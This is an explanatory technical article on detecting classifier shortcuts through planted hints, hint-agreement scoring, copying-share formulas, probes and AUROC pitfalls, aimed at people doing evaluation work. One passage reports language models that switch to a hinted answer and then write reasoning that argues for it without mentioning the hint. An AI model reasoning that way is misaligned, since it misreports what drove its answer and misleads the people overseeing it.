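# Detecting a model's use of shortcuts with hint agreement and internal probes

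## Shortcuts, hints and probes

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training data by using a cue that is not part of the intended task. A network meant to recognise cows may learn to recognise grass, since most photographs of cows have grass in them. It then labels ordinary cow pictures correctly but fails on a cow standing on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under this name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The phenomenon is older than neural networks, and psychologists who study animals call it unintended cue learning. The paper describes rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, until experimenters controlled for smell and found that the rats had been smelling the paint.

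Shortcuts in text are harder to spot than grass in a photo. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined BERT, a language model from 2018, on a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, and the model has to pick the assumption under which the reason supports the claim. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason might be that people can choose not to use Google. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people without training in the task.

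However, the word "not" appeared more often in the right assumptions. In 64% of items, only one of the two candidates contained it, and picking that candidate gave the right answer 61% of the time. Other common words helped in the same way. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the candidates alone, without the claim or reason, it still scored 71%. They then added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the right answer swapped, so that each cue word appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and guessing would score 50%.

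*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives the general condition for shortcuts by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. A model that relies on the spurious part therefore gains accuracy in training and loses it in deployment.

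A model may not learn a cue of this sort even when the cue is in its training data, so one has to measure whether it does. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained sound classifiers on recordings that paired each target sound with a particular background, such as applause with laughter in the background, and then tested them with and without that background. Without it, the classifiers for applause, birds, cars and liquids found significantly fewer of the true cases. The classifier for dogs, whose training recordings had a clock in the background, showed no significant change.

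### Why held-out data does not expose a shortcut

Developers usually test a trained model on held-out data, which are items from the same source that they kept out of training. They normally choose these items at random, so the held-out data keeps the same cues. If nine in ten cows in the full collection stand on grass, about nine in ten will in the held-out data too.

Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the problem: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three score well on new pictures from the same generator, so testing on those pictures doesn't reveal which rule the network learned. When the researchers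 moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy dropped to chance, which showed that it had learned position. This second test is an out-of-distribution test, meaning that its data differ in kind from the training data. It exposed the shortcut because it changed the shapes' positions. Changing only their sizes would have exposed a pixel-counting rule but not this one.

### Two senses of overfitting

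People often say that a model with a shortcut has "overfitted", but the word covers two different faults. A model can overfit to individual training items, in effect storing their answers. This fault can be detected from the gap between a high score on the training items and a low score on held-out ones. A model can also overfit to a correlation. This produces no gap, because the correlation also holds in the held-out data, and the score drops only on items where the correlation does not hold.

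| What the model has learned | Training items | Held-out items, same source | Items with the cue broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training items by heart | high | low | low |
| A shortcut | high | high | low |
| The intended task | high | high | high |

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, measured the difference in language models. They trained the OLMo-2 models further on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, giving each type of fact its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts in the training wording and 93% when synonyms replaced the key words, so it had not just memorised sentences word for word. It also completed 93% with antonyms, which destroy the meaning but keep the pattern. But when the researchers put facts into the sentence pattern of a different type of fact,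 accuracy in the training wording fell from 94% to 40%.

Both faults can occur in one model. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how this usually happens in ordinary classifiers. The model first learns to classify most items confidently and correctly from the cue. The error on those items is then close to zero, so little pressure remains to learn the intended features, and the model memorises the few items on which the cue fails. A model that relies on grass can therefore still score well on the beach cows in its training set, so a test for that reliance needs new beach cows.

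### Hints

A hint is a cue, planted or natural, that points to one answer, called the hint label, which may be right or wrong. Grass is a natural hint with the hint label "cow". A model can receive a hint and ignore it, because a hint is part of the input, while a shortcut is part of the model. Researchers like to plant hints because they then know what each one points to and can decide how often it is right. They control neither of these with grass.

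With a language model the hint usually goes into the prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three open models multiple-choice questions with three kinds of hint:

- a sentence stating that an expert indicates a certain answer
- an earlier reply, presented as the model's own, that already gives the answer
- a tag in the prompt's markup that labels one option as the correct choice

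They built one version of each question for each answer option, with the hint pointing to that option. A question with four options therefore had one version with a correct hint and three with wrong hints.

The models in this experiment also wrote a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model produces before its answer. This text often does not mention whether the hint mattered. A model may change its answer to the hinted option and then argue for that option as though there had been no hint. A tester therefore needs other evidence, either from the pattern of answers over many items or from inside the model.

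### Activations and linear probes

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Current language models are mostly transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a series of layers, keeping a running list of numbers for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this list, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds its output to. The list at layer 20 is therefore the token's initial encoding plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added. The phrase "the activations at layer 20 on the last token of the prompt" refers to one such list, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers.

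A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from these vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The simplest version, for a property with two values, works as follows.

1. Run the model on a set of items and save the activation vector **h** at one chosen layer and token for each item.
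2. Attach a label to each vector, for example 1 if the hint in that prompt points to option A and 0 if it points elsewhere.
3. Fit a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in **h** by a weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and turns the sum into a probability: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*)). The fitting procedure chooses the weights **w** and the constant *b* that make the labels in the training set most probable.
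4. Score the probe on held-out items.

Fitting the probe changes only **w** and *b*, not the model. In *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019) therefore call a probe in this mode a passive observer. They studied networks on block towers and, in a side experiment, on handwritten digits.

The held-out score matters more here than usual because, with thousands of numbers per vector and perhaps a few hundred items, a linear classifier can often find weights that fit any labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio warn that probe measurements would be meaningless in that situation, and they reduce the number of features in the largest layers to avoid it. The split also needs care when several prompts share a question. Mirtaheri and Belkin put all the hinted versions of a question on the same side of the split so that the probe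 isn't tested on near-copies of its training items.

When a probe does well on held-out items, the property is decodable from the activations at that point, which means only that this kind of classifier can read it there. Alain and Bengio fitted probes along ResNet-50, an image network, to predict what was in the picture. The probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time, and the one on the last block was wrong 31% of the time. No layer can contain more information about the picture than the pixels do, but the information became easier to read with a weighted sum from layer to layer. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person who needs to run away can only use the photograph.

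A probe can score well even on an untrained model. In a small digit-recognition network with random weights, the same researchers found that the probe's error fell from 8% on the input to 2% on later layers. A probe's score on a trained model therefore means little without its score on an untrained one for comparison.

### AUROC

A probe gives each item a score between 0 and 1, and turning that score into a yes or no requires a threshold. Many studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) so that the result doesn't depend on one threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

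AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score, with ties counting as half. For example, a probe might give scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three prompts whose hint points to A (the positives), and 0.6 and 0.2 to two whose hint points elsewhere (the negatives). The positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Accuracy depends on the threshold. On these five prompts, it is four out of five with a threshold of 0.65 and three out of five with a threshold of 0.5. A useless detector can also have high accuracy. If one case in a hundred is positive, a detector that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

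An AUROC still depends on which positives and negatives go into the pairs, and a shortcut can inflate it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from the first system and 1.2% of those from the second. On held-out X-rays from both, the network reached an AUROC of 0.931. But a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital system alone reached 0.861, because in most pairs the sick patient came from the first system and the healthy one from the second. Within each system, where that rule can't distinguish patients, the network scored 0.805 and 0.733. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815, though this figure is uncertain by about 0.07 either way because there were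 only 39 pneumonia cases.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers drew new training samples with the same total number of cases and varied only how the cases were split between the two systems. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the two systems it was trained on. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score rose on those two systems but not in Indiana. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar failure in networks for detecting COVID-19, which lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

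After planting a hint to test for a suspected shortcut, a researcher needs to determine whether the model follows the hint, and whether a probe's success in reading the hint from the activations shows that it does. Information is present in the activations if it can be decoded from them, whether or not the model uses it. The model uses the information if changing it inside the model would change the model's answers.

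## Scoring a classifier against the hint and against the truth

To test whether a classifier relies on a planted hint, the tester compares its answers with the correct labels to get the true accuracy, and compares the same answers with the hint labels to get the hint agreement. The two scores are easy to interpret only if the hints in the test set carry no information about the correct answers, so most of the work goes into building that test set.

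### The procedure

Suppose the task has K possible answers, such as the ten digits.

1. Choose the hint's reliability q, the share of training items on which it points to the correct answer. On each training item, let the hint point to the correct answer with probability q and otherwise to one of the K − 1 wrong answers at random.
2. Train the classifier as usual. If there is time, train a second one as a control, on the same items but with random hints.
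3. Build an independent test set from new items. For each item, draw the hint label at random from all K answers without looking at the correct one.
4. Run the classifier on this set once and save its answers.
5. Count the answers that equal the correct label and the answers that equal the hint label, and divide each count by the number of items.

Step 1 changes only the input and leaves the training labels correct. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) makes the same distinction for its two-valued planted cues, which agree with the label at a chosen rate in training and about half the time at test.

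With K possible answers, a hint carries no information when it is right one time in K, which is half the time only when there are two answers. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the information a hint carries about the answer, in bits, as log₂K + q·log₂q + (1 − q)·log₂((1 − q)/(K − 1)), where q is the fraction of the time the hint is right. For ten answers, this comes to 3.32 bits for a hint that is always right, 2.54 for one that is right 90% of the time and 0.74 for one that is right half the time. It falls to zero at 10%, then rises again to 0.15 bits for a hint that is never right, because such a hint rules out one answer.

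Drawing the hints at random in step 3 makes them independent of the true labels on average, but in a small test set some association remains by chance. A tester can remove it by running every test item K times, once with each possible hint, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did. The hint is then right in exactly one of every K runs.

The control in step 2 shows how well the same architecture does when the hint offers no advantage. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) used such controls for models trained by reinforcement learning to rate image quality. The researchers planted four cues, one at a time, and trained models on data where the cue correlated with the human ratings and controls on data where it was independent of them. When the cue still correlated with the ratings at test time, the models ranked images better than their controls, with rank correlations 0.026 to 0.069 higher. When the researchers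 reversed the cue, every model did worse than its control, which shows that the earlier gain came from the cue.

Scoring the model before training is also useful, because a tester can't tell from the final model alone how much of its dependence on the cue came from training. In the same experiments, the model's ratings already shifted with the cue before reinforcement learning. Training with independent cues almost removed the shift, and training with correlated cues made it much larger.

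### The digit experiment

Fuchs and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The hint was a separate one-hot input of ten numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in the position of the hinted digit. The image encoder had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, while the hint encoder only multiplied the ten numbers by a single learned weight. A final layer received both encoders' outputs and chose the digit. This network can pass the hint straight through to its output and ignore the image.

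The researchers varied the hint quality, q_h, which is the reliability q of the procedure above. At q_h = 1.0 the hint was right on every training item, and at q_h = 0.5 it was right on half of them. At test time the hint was independent of the digit. The researchers scored the classifier's answers from 100 runs against the true digits and against the hints, and plotted each as a set of curves.

They took high hint agreement as strong overfitting to a correlation, and high true accuracy as a sign that the network had learned to recognise digits. With perfect hints (q_h = 1.0) and no countermeasure, the classifier predicted the hint with high accuracy, and they concluded that it relied purely on the hint. This is expected, because the hint alone is enough to bring the training error to zero.

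Adversarial training, which here rewards the hint encoder for making the hint hard to read, lowered hint agreement and raised true accuracy. The encoder can hide the hint by moving its one weight towards zero, and the classifier then has to learn from the images.

In a second variant, the researchers put the hint into the image by changing some of its pixels. One encoder now processes the digit and the hint together, so no single weight can switch the hint off. This is closer to a natural hint such as grass, which appears in the same picture as the cow. The researchers used 100 classes of hint and did 20 runs.

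The same scoring works for both variants, but when there are more kinds of hint than answers, the tester also needs a table showing which answer each kind points to. In the formulas below, K is always the number of answers, so for digits it is ten however many kinds of hint there are.

### From two scores to a copying share

Very high or very low scores are easy to interpret, but most classifiers score somewhere in between. We can convert the two scores into two more useful numbers, c and a, using a simple model of the classifier. In this model, the classifier copies the hint on a share c of the items and works out the answer itself on the rest, where it is right with probability a. We also assume that the hints in the test set are independent of the correct answers and equally likely to be any of the possible answers.

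On the copied items, the answer always equals the hint label. On the others it equals the hint label only by coincidence, which happens one time in K. The hint agreement H is therefore

H = c + (1 − c)/K.

For true accuracy the roles swap. A copied answer is correct only when the hint happens to be right, one time in K, and the classifier's own answers are correct with probability a. The true accuracy T is therefore

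T = c/K + (1 − c)a.

The first equation contains only c, so one can solve it directly and put the result into the second:

c = (KH − 1)/(K − 1)

a = (T − c/K)/(1 − c).

Suppose a classifier for the ten digits copies the hint on 60% of items and is 95% accurate on the rest. Its hint agreement is 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64, and its true accuracy is 0.6/10 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.44. A tester who sees only these two scores can recover the copying rate, c = (6.4 − 1)/9 = 0.6, and the accuracy on the remaining items, a = (0.44 − 0.06)/0.4 = 0.95.

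A weak digit classifier that ignores the hint could also have a true accuracy of 0.44, but its hint agreement would be 0.10. The table shows how 1,000 answers from each classifier would divide on average.

| Of 1,000 answers | Copies on 60%, otherwise 95% accurate | Never copies, 44% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the correct label and the hint label | 98 | 44 |
| Equal to the hint label only | 542 | 56 |
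| Equal to the correct label only | 342 | 396 |
| Equal to neither | 18 | 504 |
| **True accuracy** | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| **Hint agreement** | 0.64 | 0.10 |

Both classifiers give 560 wrong answers. Nearly all of the copier's wrong answers match the hint, compared with only one in ten of the weak classifier's. True accuracy can't show this difference because it counts all wrong answers alike. To improve, the copier has to stop using the hint, since it can already recognise digits, whereas the weak classifier has to get better at recognising them.

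The copier's two scores add up to 1.08. The sum can exceed 1 because a correct answer counts towards both scores when the hint is also correct. The hint is correct on one in K test items, so the sum can be at most 1 + 1/K, or 1.10 for ten possible answers. This limit holds even for classifiers that don't fit the copying model. A sum clearly above it means the hints were not independent of the correct answers or the scoring contains a mistake.

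The copying share c is the S coefficient, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954, applied to agreement between the classifier and the hint. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between human annotators, gives S as 1 − K(1 − P)/(K − 1), where P is the share of items on which two annotators agree. This simplifies to (KP − 1)/(K − 1), the formula for c. According to the guide, S is rarely used because it assumes that all categories are equally likely, which is seldom true of human annotators. This main objection does not apply to a hint test in which the tester assigns hint labels uniformly at random, because each label then has a 1/K chance of matching an independent answer, even if the classifier strongly favours some answers.

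When the hint labels are unevenly distributed, the chance level is no longer 1/K. Cohen's kappa, which the same guide covers, replaces 1/K with the agreement expected from how often each label appears in the classifier's predictions and in the hints.

### How many test items the estimate needs

The standard error of H on n separate test items is √(H(1 − H)/n), and the standard error of c is K/(K − 1) times as large. For the copier above, c = 0.60 has a 95% margin of about ±0.03 with 1,000 items and about ±0.10 with 100.

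Tasks with two answers need many more items, since half of all answers match the hint by coincidence. With ten answers and 1,000 items, the estimated copying share has a standard error of about 0.01 near zero, so the tester would probably detect a true share of 0.05. With two answers, the standard error is about 0.03, and the same share would be hard to distinguish from zero.

The estimate of a depends only on the items where the classifier did not copy the hint, so it becomes unreliable as c approaches 1. If the classifier copies the hint every time, the formula for a divides zero by zero. The classifier may still have learned something about digits, but its answers give no evidence of it.

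### What ordinary held-out data would show

On ordinary held-out data, where the hint is as reliable as in training, a copied answer is right with probability q instead of 1/K. The accuracy is therefore

cq + (1 − c)a,

provided that the wrong hints fall on easy and hard items alike. A pure copier has c = 1 and scores exactly q. With hints that are 90% reliable, it scores 90% on held-out digits without using the image at all.

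| Ten answers, hints 90% reliable in training | Ordinary held-out accuracy | True accuracy, independent test set | Hint agreement, independent test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never copies, 95% accurate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Copies on 60%, otherwise 95% accurate | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Always copies | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Never copies, 44% accurate | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The first three classifiers score within five points of each other on held-out data, although one never copies the hint and another always does. If the hints were 95% reliable, the three would score the same, because copying and solving would be equally accurate. If the hints were always right, the classifier that copies on 60% of items would score 0.98, higher than the one that solves every item itself.

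Held-out accuracy identifies the weak classifier in the last row. A tester who has both accuracies could therefore suspect copying when accuracy falls between the two test sets, as it does from 0.92 to 0.44 in the second row. But accuracy can also fall because the second test set is harder or noisier. Hint agreement helps separate the two causes, because errors due to a harder or noisier test set would match the hint no more often than chance.

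Park and colleagues trained two classifiers that had nearly equal held-out scores but performed very differently when the hint was wrong. They laid textures over photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of object, so that each texture pointed to one kind. They then fitted linear classifiers to the output of a pretrained vision transformer, an image network whose weights they left unchanged. The first classifier learned from photographs whose texture matched the object half the time, and the second from degraded photographs whose texture always matched. On held-out items with informative textures, they scored 0.894 and 0.891. On items where the texture always pointed to a wrong object, the first was right 72.5% of the time and the second 3.7%. The second chose the object indicated by the texture on 85.1% of these items.

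### When the hint is always wrong

That last test used a conflict test set, in which the hint never points to the correct answer. Conflict sets are common because every item on them forces a choice between the hint and the truth. They need different formulas, however. A copied answer is now always wrong. An answer that the classifier works out itself matches the hint only if it is wrong and happens to be that particular wrong answer out of K − 1. If it spreads its errors evenly,

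H = c + (1 − c)(1 − a)/(K − 1)

T = (1 − c)a

and solving for c gives

c = ((K − 1)H + T − 1)/(K − 2).

On a conflict set, the hint agreement expected from a classifier that ignores the hint depends on its accuracy. For accuracy a and K possible answers, it is (1 − a)/(K − 1). With ten answers, this is 0.06 for a classifier that is 44% accurate and below 0.01 for one that is 95% accurate. On an independent test set, it would be 0.10 for both. A tester who compares hint agreement on a conflict set with 1/K can therefore miss a good deal of copying.

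Park and colleagues also ran a version with handwritten digits. They filled the strokes with textures, each assigned to one of the ten digits, and set how often the texture matched the digit. They then fitted linear classifiers to ten fixed representations of the images, including raw pixels, networks with random weights and several pretrained networks. The scores below are their averages over the ten representations and five random seeds. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to those averages.

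| Texture matches digit in training | Accuracy, matched items | True accuracy, conflict items | Hint agreement, conflict items | Copying share c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.090 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 | 0.97 |

The top row is a control, since a texture that matches the digit one time in ten carries no information about it. Its hint agreement of 0.051 is about what the formula gives for a classifier that ignores the texture and is 59% accurate. Down the table, accuracy on matched items rises with every row, while true accuracy on conflict items falls. The classifier in the bottom row is the best of the five by held-out accuracy, the usual standard.

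The largest change comes between 75% and 100%. At 75%, a classifier that relies on the texture is penalised on the quarter of training items where the texture doesn't match, but at 100% there are no such items. A tester who wants to know whether a model can pick up a particular cue should therefore include the fully reliable case. To find out what the model would do with a natural cue, the tester should make the planted hint about as reliable as that cue.

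The copying share in the middle rows summarizes how strongly the answers follow the texture, rather than counting copied items. At 50%, the formulas give c = 0.13 and a = 0.58, which imply an accuracy of at most 0.64 on matched items, well below the observed 0.861. The classifiers probably combined the evidence from texture and shape on each item, as linear classifiers do.

These results also apply only to the fitted classifiers. The pretrained networks underneath were never trained on the textures, so the scores don't show that those networks relied on texture in their own training.

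In another experiment, the same researchers trained whole networks on the textured photographs, first with uninformative textures and then with highly reliable ones. After the first stage, hint agreement on conflict items was 0.068, which the formula converts to a copying share of about zero. After one pass through the photographs with reliable textures, hint agreement was 0.827 and the copying share about 0.81. A hint score therefore applies to a model at one stage of training, and the tester has to repeat the test after any further training on data that contains the cue.

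With two possible answers, a conflict set can't distinguish copying the hint from being weak at the task. The hint always points to the one wrong answer, so every error matches the hint, H is 1 − T, and the denominator in the formula for c is zero. A true accuracy of 0.40 could come from a classifier that copies the hint on 60% of items and is otherwise perfect, or from one that ignores the hint and is slightly worse than guessing. A tester with a two-way task should use an independent test set, which includes items where the hint is right.

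### Estimating the copying share from accuracy alone

A tester can estimate the copying share, c, from an independent test set even if the only records are of which answers and which hints were right, not of the answers themselves. Let a be the classifier's accuracy when it tries to solve an item instead of copying. Where the hint is right, the classifier is correct if it either copies or solves the item, so its accuracy is c + (1 − c)a. Where the hint is wrong, it is correct only if it solves the item, so its accuracy is (1 − c)a. Subtracting the second accuracy from the first gives c.

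In the 1,000-item example, the hint is right on 100 items, and the copier classifies 98 of them correctly. It classifies 342 of the other 900 correctly. Its accuracies are 0.98 and 0.38, and the difference is 0.60, as before. The weak classifier is 44% accurate in both groups, so its difference is zero.

Psychologists have used the same subtraction on people since 1991. *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026) traces it to Larry Jacoby, who wanted to separate two reasons for recognising a word from an earlier list. A person may recollect seeing the word, with probability R, or it may just feel familiar, with probability F. In one condition (I), both lead to the same response, so I = R + F − RF. In the other (E), they lead to opposite responses, and R = I − E. These are the equations above, with R in place of c and F in place of a.

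The closest parallel to a hint is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink while the printed word names the same colour or a different one. Lindsay and Jacoby gave people a short deadline so that they would make errors, and estimated how much the word and the ink each contributed to the answers. The estimate for the word was 0.56 when it matched the ink on most trials and 0.30 when it conflicted on most trials. The estimate for the ink hardly changed, at 0.84 and 0.88 respectively. People followed the word more when it was more reliable, much as the digit classifiers followed the texture.

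The method assumes that the two processes are independent. For a classifier, this means that it copies the hint as often on items it could solve as on items it couldn't. According to Balota, this assumption has been the most contested part of Jacoby's procedure.

### Several cues, and cues that nobody planted

The same answers can be scored against more than two lists of labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, recommends labelling an unbiased test set once for each cue that the model may have learned and computing an accuracy for each labelling. The model should score high on the cue it learned and close to guessing on the others. But a model that follows one cue will score close to guessing on the others only if the test set includes items on which the cues agree. On a strict conflict set, where the cues never agree, a model that follows a shortcut scores zero on the true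 labels, which is close to the 0.005 in the bottom row of the digit table.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used this method to test which cue a network relies on when several predict the answer equally well. Their training images showed simple shapes whose colour, shape, size and orientation each gave the right answer every time. At test time they varied these cues independently. With three possible answers, all three types of network agreed with colour nearly 100% of the time. For two of them, agreement with every other cue was 33.3%, the 1/K expected when a network follows only colour and the other cues are independent of it. The third, a ResNet, also followed size, shape and orientation to some extent.

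They repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age each predicted the label perfectly in training. The networks followed ethnicity most, then gender, then age. But agreement with these three cues was too low to account for the networks' perfect accuracy on photographs where all the cues pointed to the same label. The researchers suspected that the networks also used a cue they had not labelled. Hint agreement can only detect reliance on cues that the tester scores, so low agreement with every listed cue is weak evidence that a classifier uses no shortcut.

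With natural cues, the tester often can't assign the hint at random. For example, it is hard to remove a tell-tale phrase from a review without changing something else. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, starts by selecting texts already in the data that contain a suspected cue but whose correct label is not the one the cue suggests. It then compares how often the classifier gives the suggested label on these texts with how often it does so when the cue is absent. The rate without the cue replaces 1/K as the chance level, to allow for a classifier that gives some labels more often than others.

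Suppose that 200 texts contain the cue but contradict it, and the classifier gives the suggested label on 30 of them, or 15%. On 800 texts without the cue, it gives that label 40 times, or 5%. A two-proportion z-test divides the difference of 0.10 by its standard error, assuming the two rates are equal. The overall rate is 70 in 1,000, so the standard error is √(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/200 + 1/800)) = 0.020. This gives a z of about 5, which means a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance.

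*UNMASK* uses this comparison to decide which cues are worth the extra work of generating altered texts. It makes the comparison on the training data, where a classifier may have memorised the exceptions. Held-out exceptions are therefore a stronger test when there are enough of them.

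## Mistakes in reading the hint score

Hint agreement can be high even if a model never copies the hint, and low even if it often does, because the score depends on assumptions that don't hold for every test set or model. This section describes six such problems, with an example of each and a way to handle it.

### 1. The hint still predicts the answer at test time

If the hint is right on 70% of the test items, a perfect solver that never looks at the hint will still agree with it 70% of the time. With ten possible answers, the formula for independent test sets would give this solver a copying share of 0.67. Two sets of answers that are mostly right tend to agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of items even if their errors are unrelated.

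A tester can check whether a hint is informative by tabulating the hint labels against the correct labels. According to *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a cue is informative if the probability of an answer given the cue differs from the overall probability of that answer. A hint can meet this condition even if it is right only one time in K, where K is the number of classes. For example, a hint might point to each of the ten digits equally often, but always be right when it points to 3 and never be right otherwise. It would be right on only 10% of items, but it would identify every 3.

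The simplest fix is to score only the items where the hint is wrong, which lowers the perfect solver's agreement from 70% to zero. These items form a conflict test set, so the conflict formulas apply.

Weighting is an alternative that keeps all the items. Do and colleagues weight training items by 1/p(u|b), where p(u|b) is the probability of the correct answer u given the cue b, and the same weighting works on a test set. In the example, if the wrong hints fall evenly on the nine wrong answers, an item with a right hint gets a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and an item with a wrong hint gets 1/0.033, or 30. The hint is then right on a tenth of the weighted set, the rate expected by chance. But in a set of 1,000 items, the 300 with wrong hints carry 90% of the weight, and the estimate is about as precise as one from 370 unweighted items, so weighting gains little over dropping the other 700.

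### 2. There are two answers and the hint is always wrong

As the previous section explained, such a test set can't distinguish copying from weakness at the task, because every error matches the hint. A model that could solve every item but copies the hint on 20% of them has a hint agreement of 20%. So does a model that never copies and is 80% accurate. Other tests separate the two:

| Test | Copies on 20%, otherwise always right | Never copies, 80% accurate |
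|---|---|---|
| Two answers, hint always wrong: hint agreement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ten answers, hint always wrong: hint agreement | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Two answers, independent hints: hint agreement | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Two answers, no hint: true accuracy | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With ten possible answers, the weak model's errors are spread over nine wrong answers, and only one in nine matches the hint. When the hint is removed, the copier gets everything right, while the weak model does no better than before. If a network was trained with a hint in every input, removing the hint could itself cause errors, because an empty hint slot is unfamiliar input. Leaving the hint out of some training items avoids this.

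The 0.02 in the table assumes that the tester picked the wrong hint at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and models tend to choose the same ones. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), two language models' wrong answers coincide up to 3.2 times as often as they would if errors were spread evenly. If the tester used another model's wrong answers as hints, the model that never copies could reach a hint agreement of 0.07. If the tester picks wrong answers at random, the expected figure is 0.02 no matter how the model's errors cluster.

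### 3. There are too few items or training runs

With ten answer choices per item and 1,000 items, the standard error of hint agreement around chance is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or about 0.0095. A model that ignores the hint could easily score 0.11, which is about one standard error above chance, but a score of 0.13 is about three above. With 100 items, the standard error is 0.03, and even 0.15 would be weak evidence of copying. Testing many cues also makes false positives more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, a tester who checks 20 cues that a model ignores should expect one to look significant.

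When there are few questions but enough compute for extra runs, it helps to run every question once with each possible hint. A model that ignores the hint and always answers a question the same way will match the hint in one of the K versions of each question, so its hint agreement is exactly 1/K, with no sampling error. Suppose a model copies on 5% of questions, whichever answer the hint points to. With two answers and 1,000 questions, the standard error of its copying share is about 0.007 with this design and 0.03 with one random hint per question. The sample size in this calculation is the number of questions, not the number of prompts.

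These standard errors account only for the choice of items. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs, because the same method can produce a model that copies in one run and not in another. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on feedback from a larger one that sometimes made a planted error. In one of its longer experiments, the small model learned to make the error as often as the larger one in three of eight runs with different random seeds, and did not adopt it in the other five.

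### 4. Two models share a mistake without copying

Researchers also measure a form of hint agreement when one model learns from another, with the teaching model's answers in place of the hint labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how well people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. They trained this small model, the supervisor, on true labels and had it label new items. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, and another copy of the larger model on true labels for comparison. The students usually became more accurate than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically closed about half of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the copy trained on true labels.

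To find out how much the students copied their supervisors, Burns and colleagues measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which both models gave the same answer. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. The actual students often agreed noticeably more than that, so the researchers concluded that the students were imitating some of their supervisors' errors. Larger students repeated fewer of these errors than smaller ones.

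If a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, the two models share errors. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, points out that this is not overfitting to single items, because the scores come from a separate test set. It may not be copying either, since both models may fail on the same hard items. A student no larger than its supervisor would make many of the same mistakes even if it were trained on true labels. The language tasks also had only two answers each, so on items the supervisor got wrong, any error by the student counted as agreement.

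A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how large this effect can be. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on a share of items equal to

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

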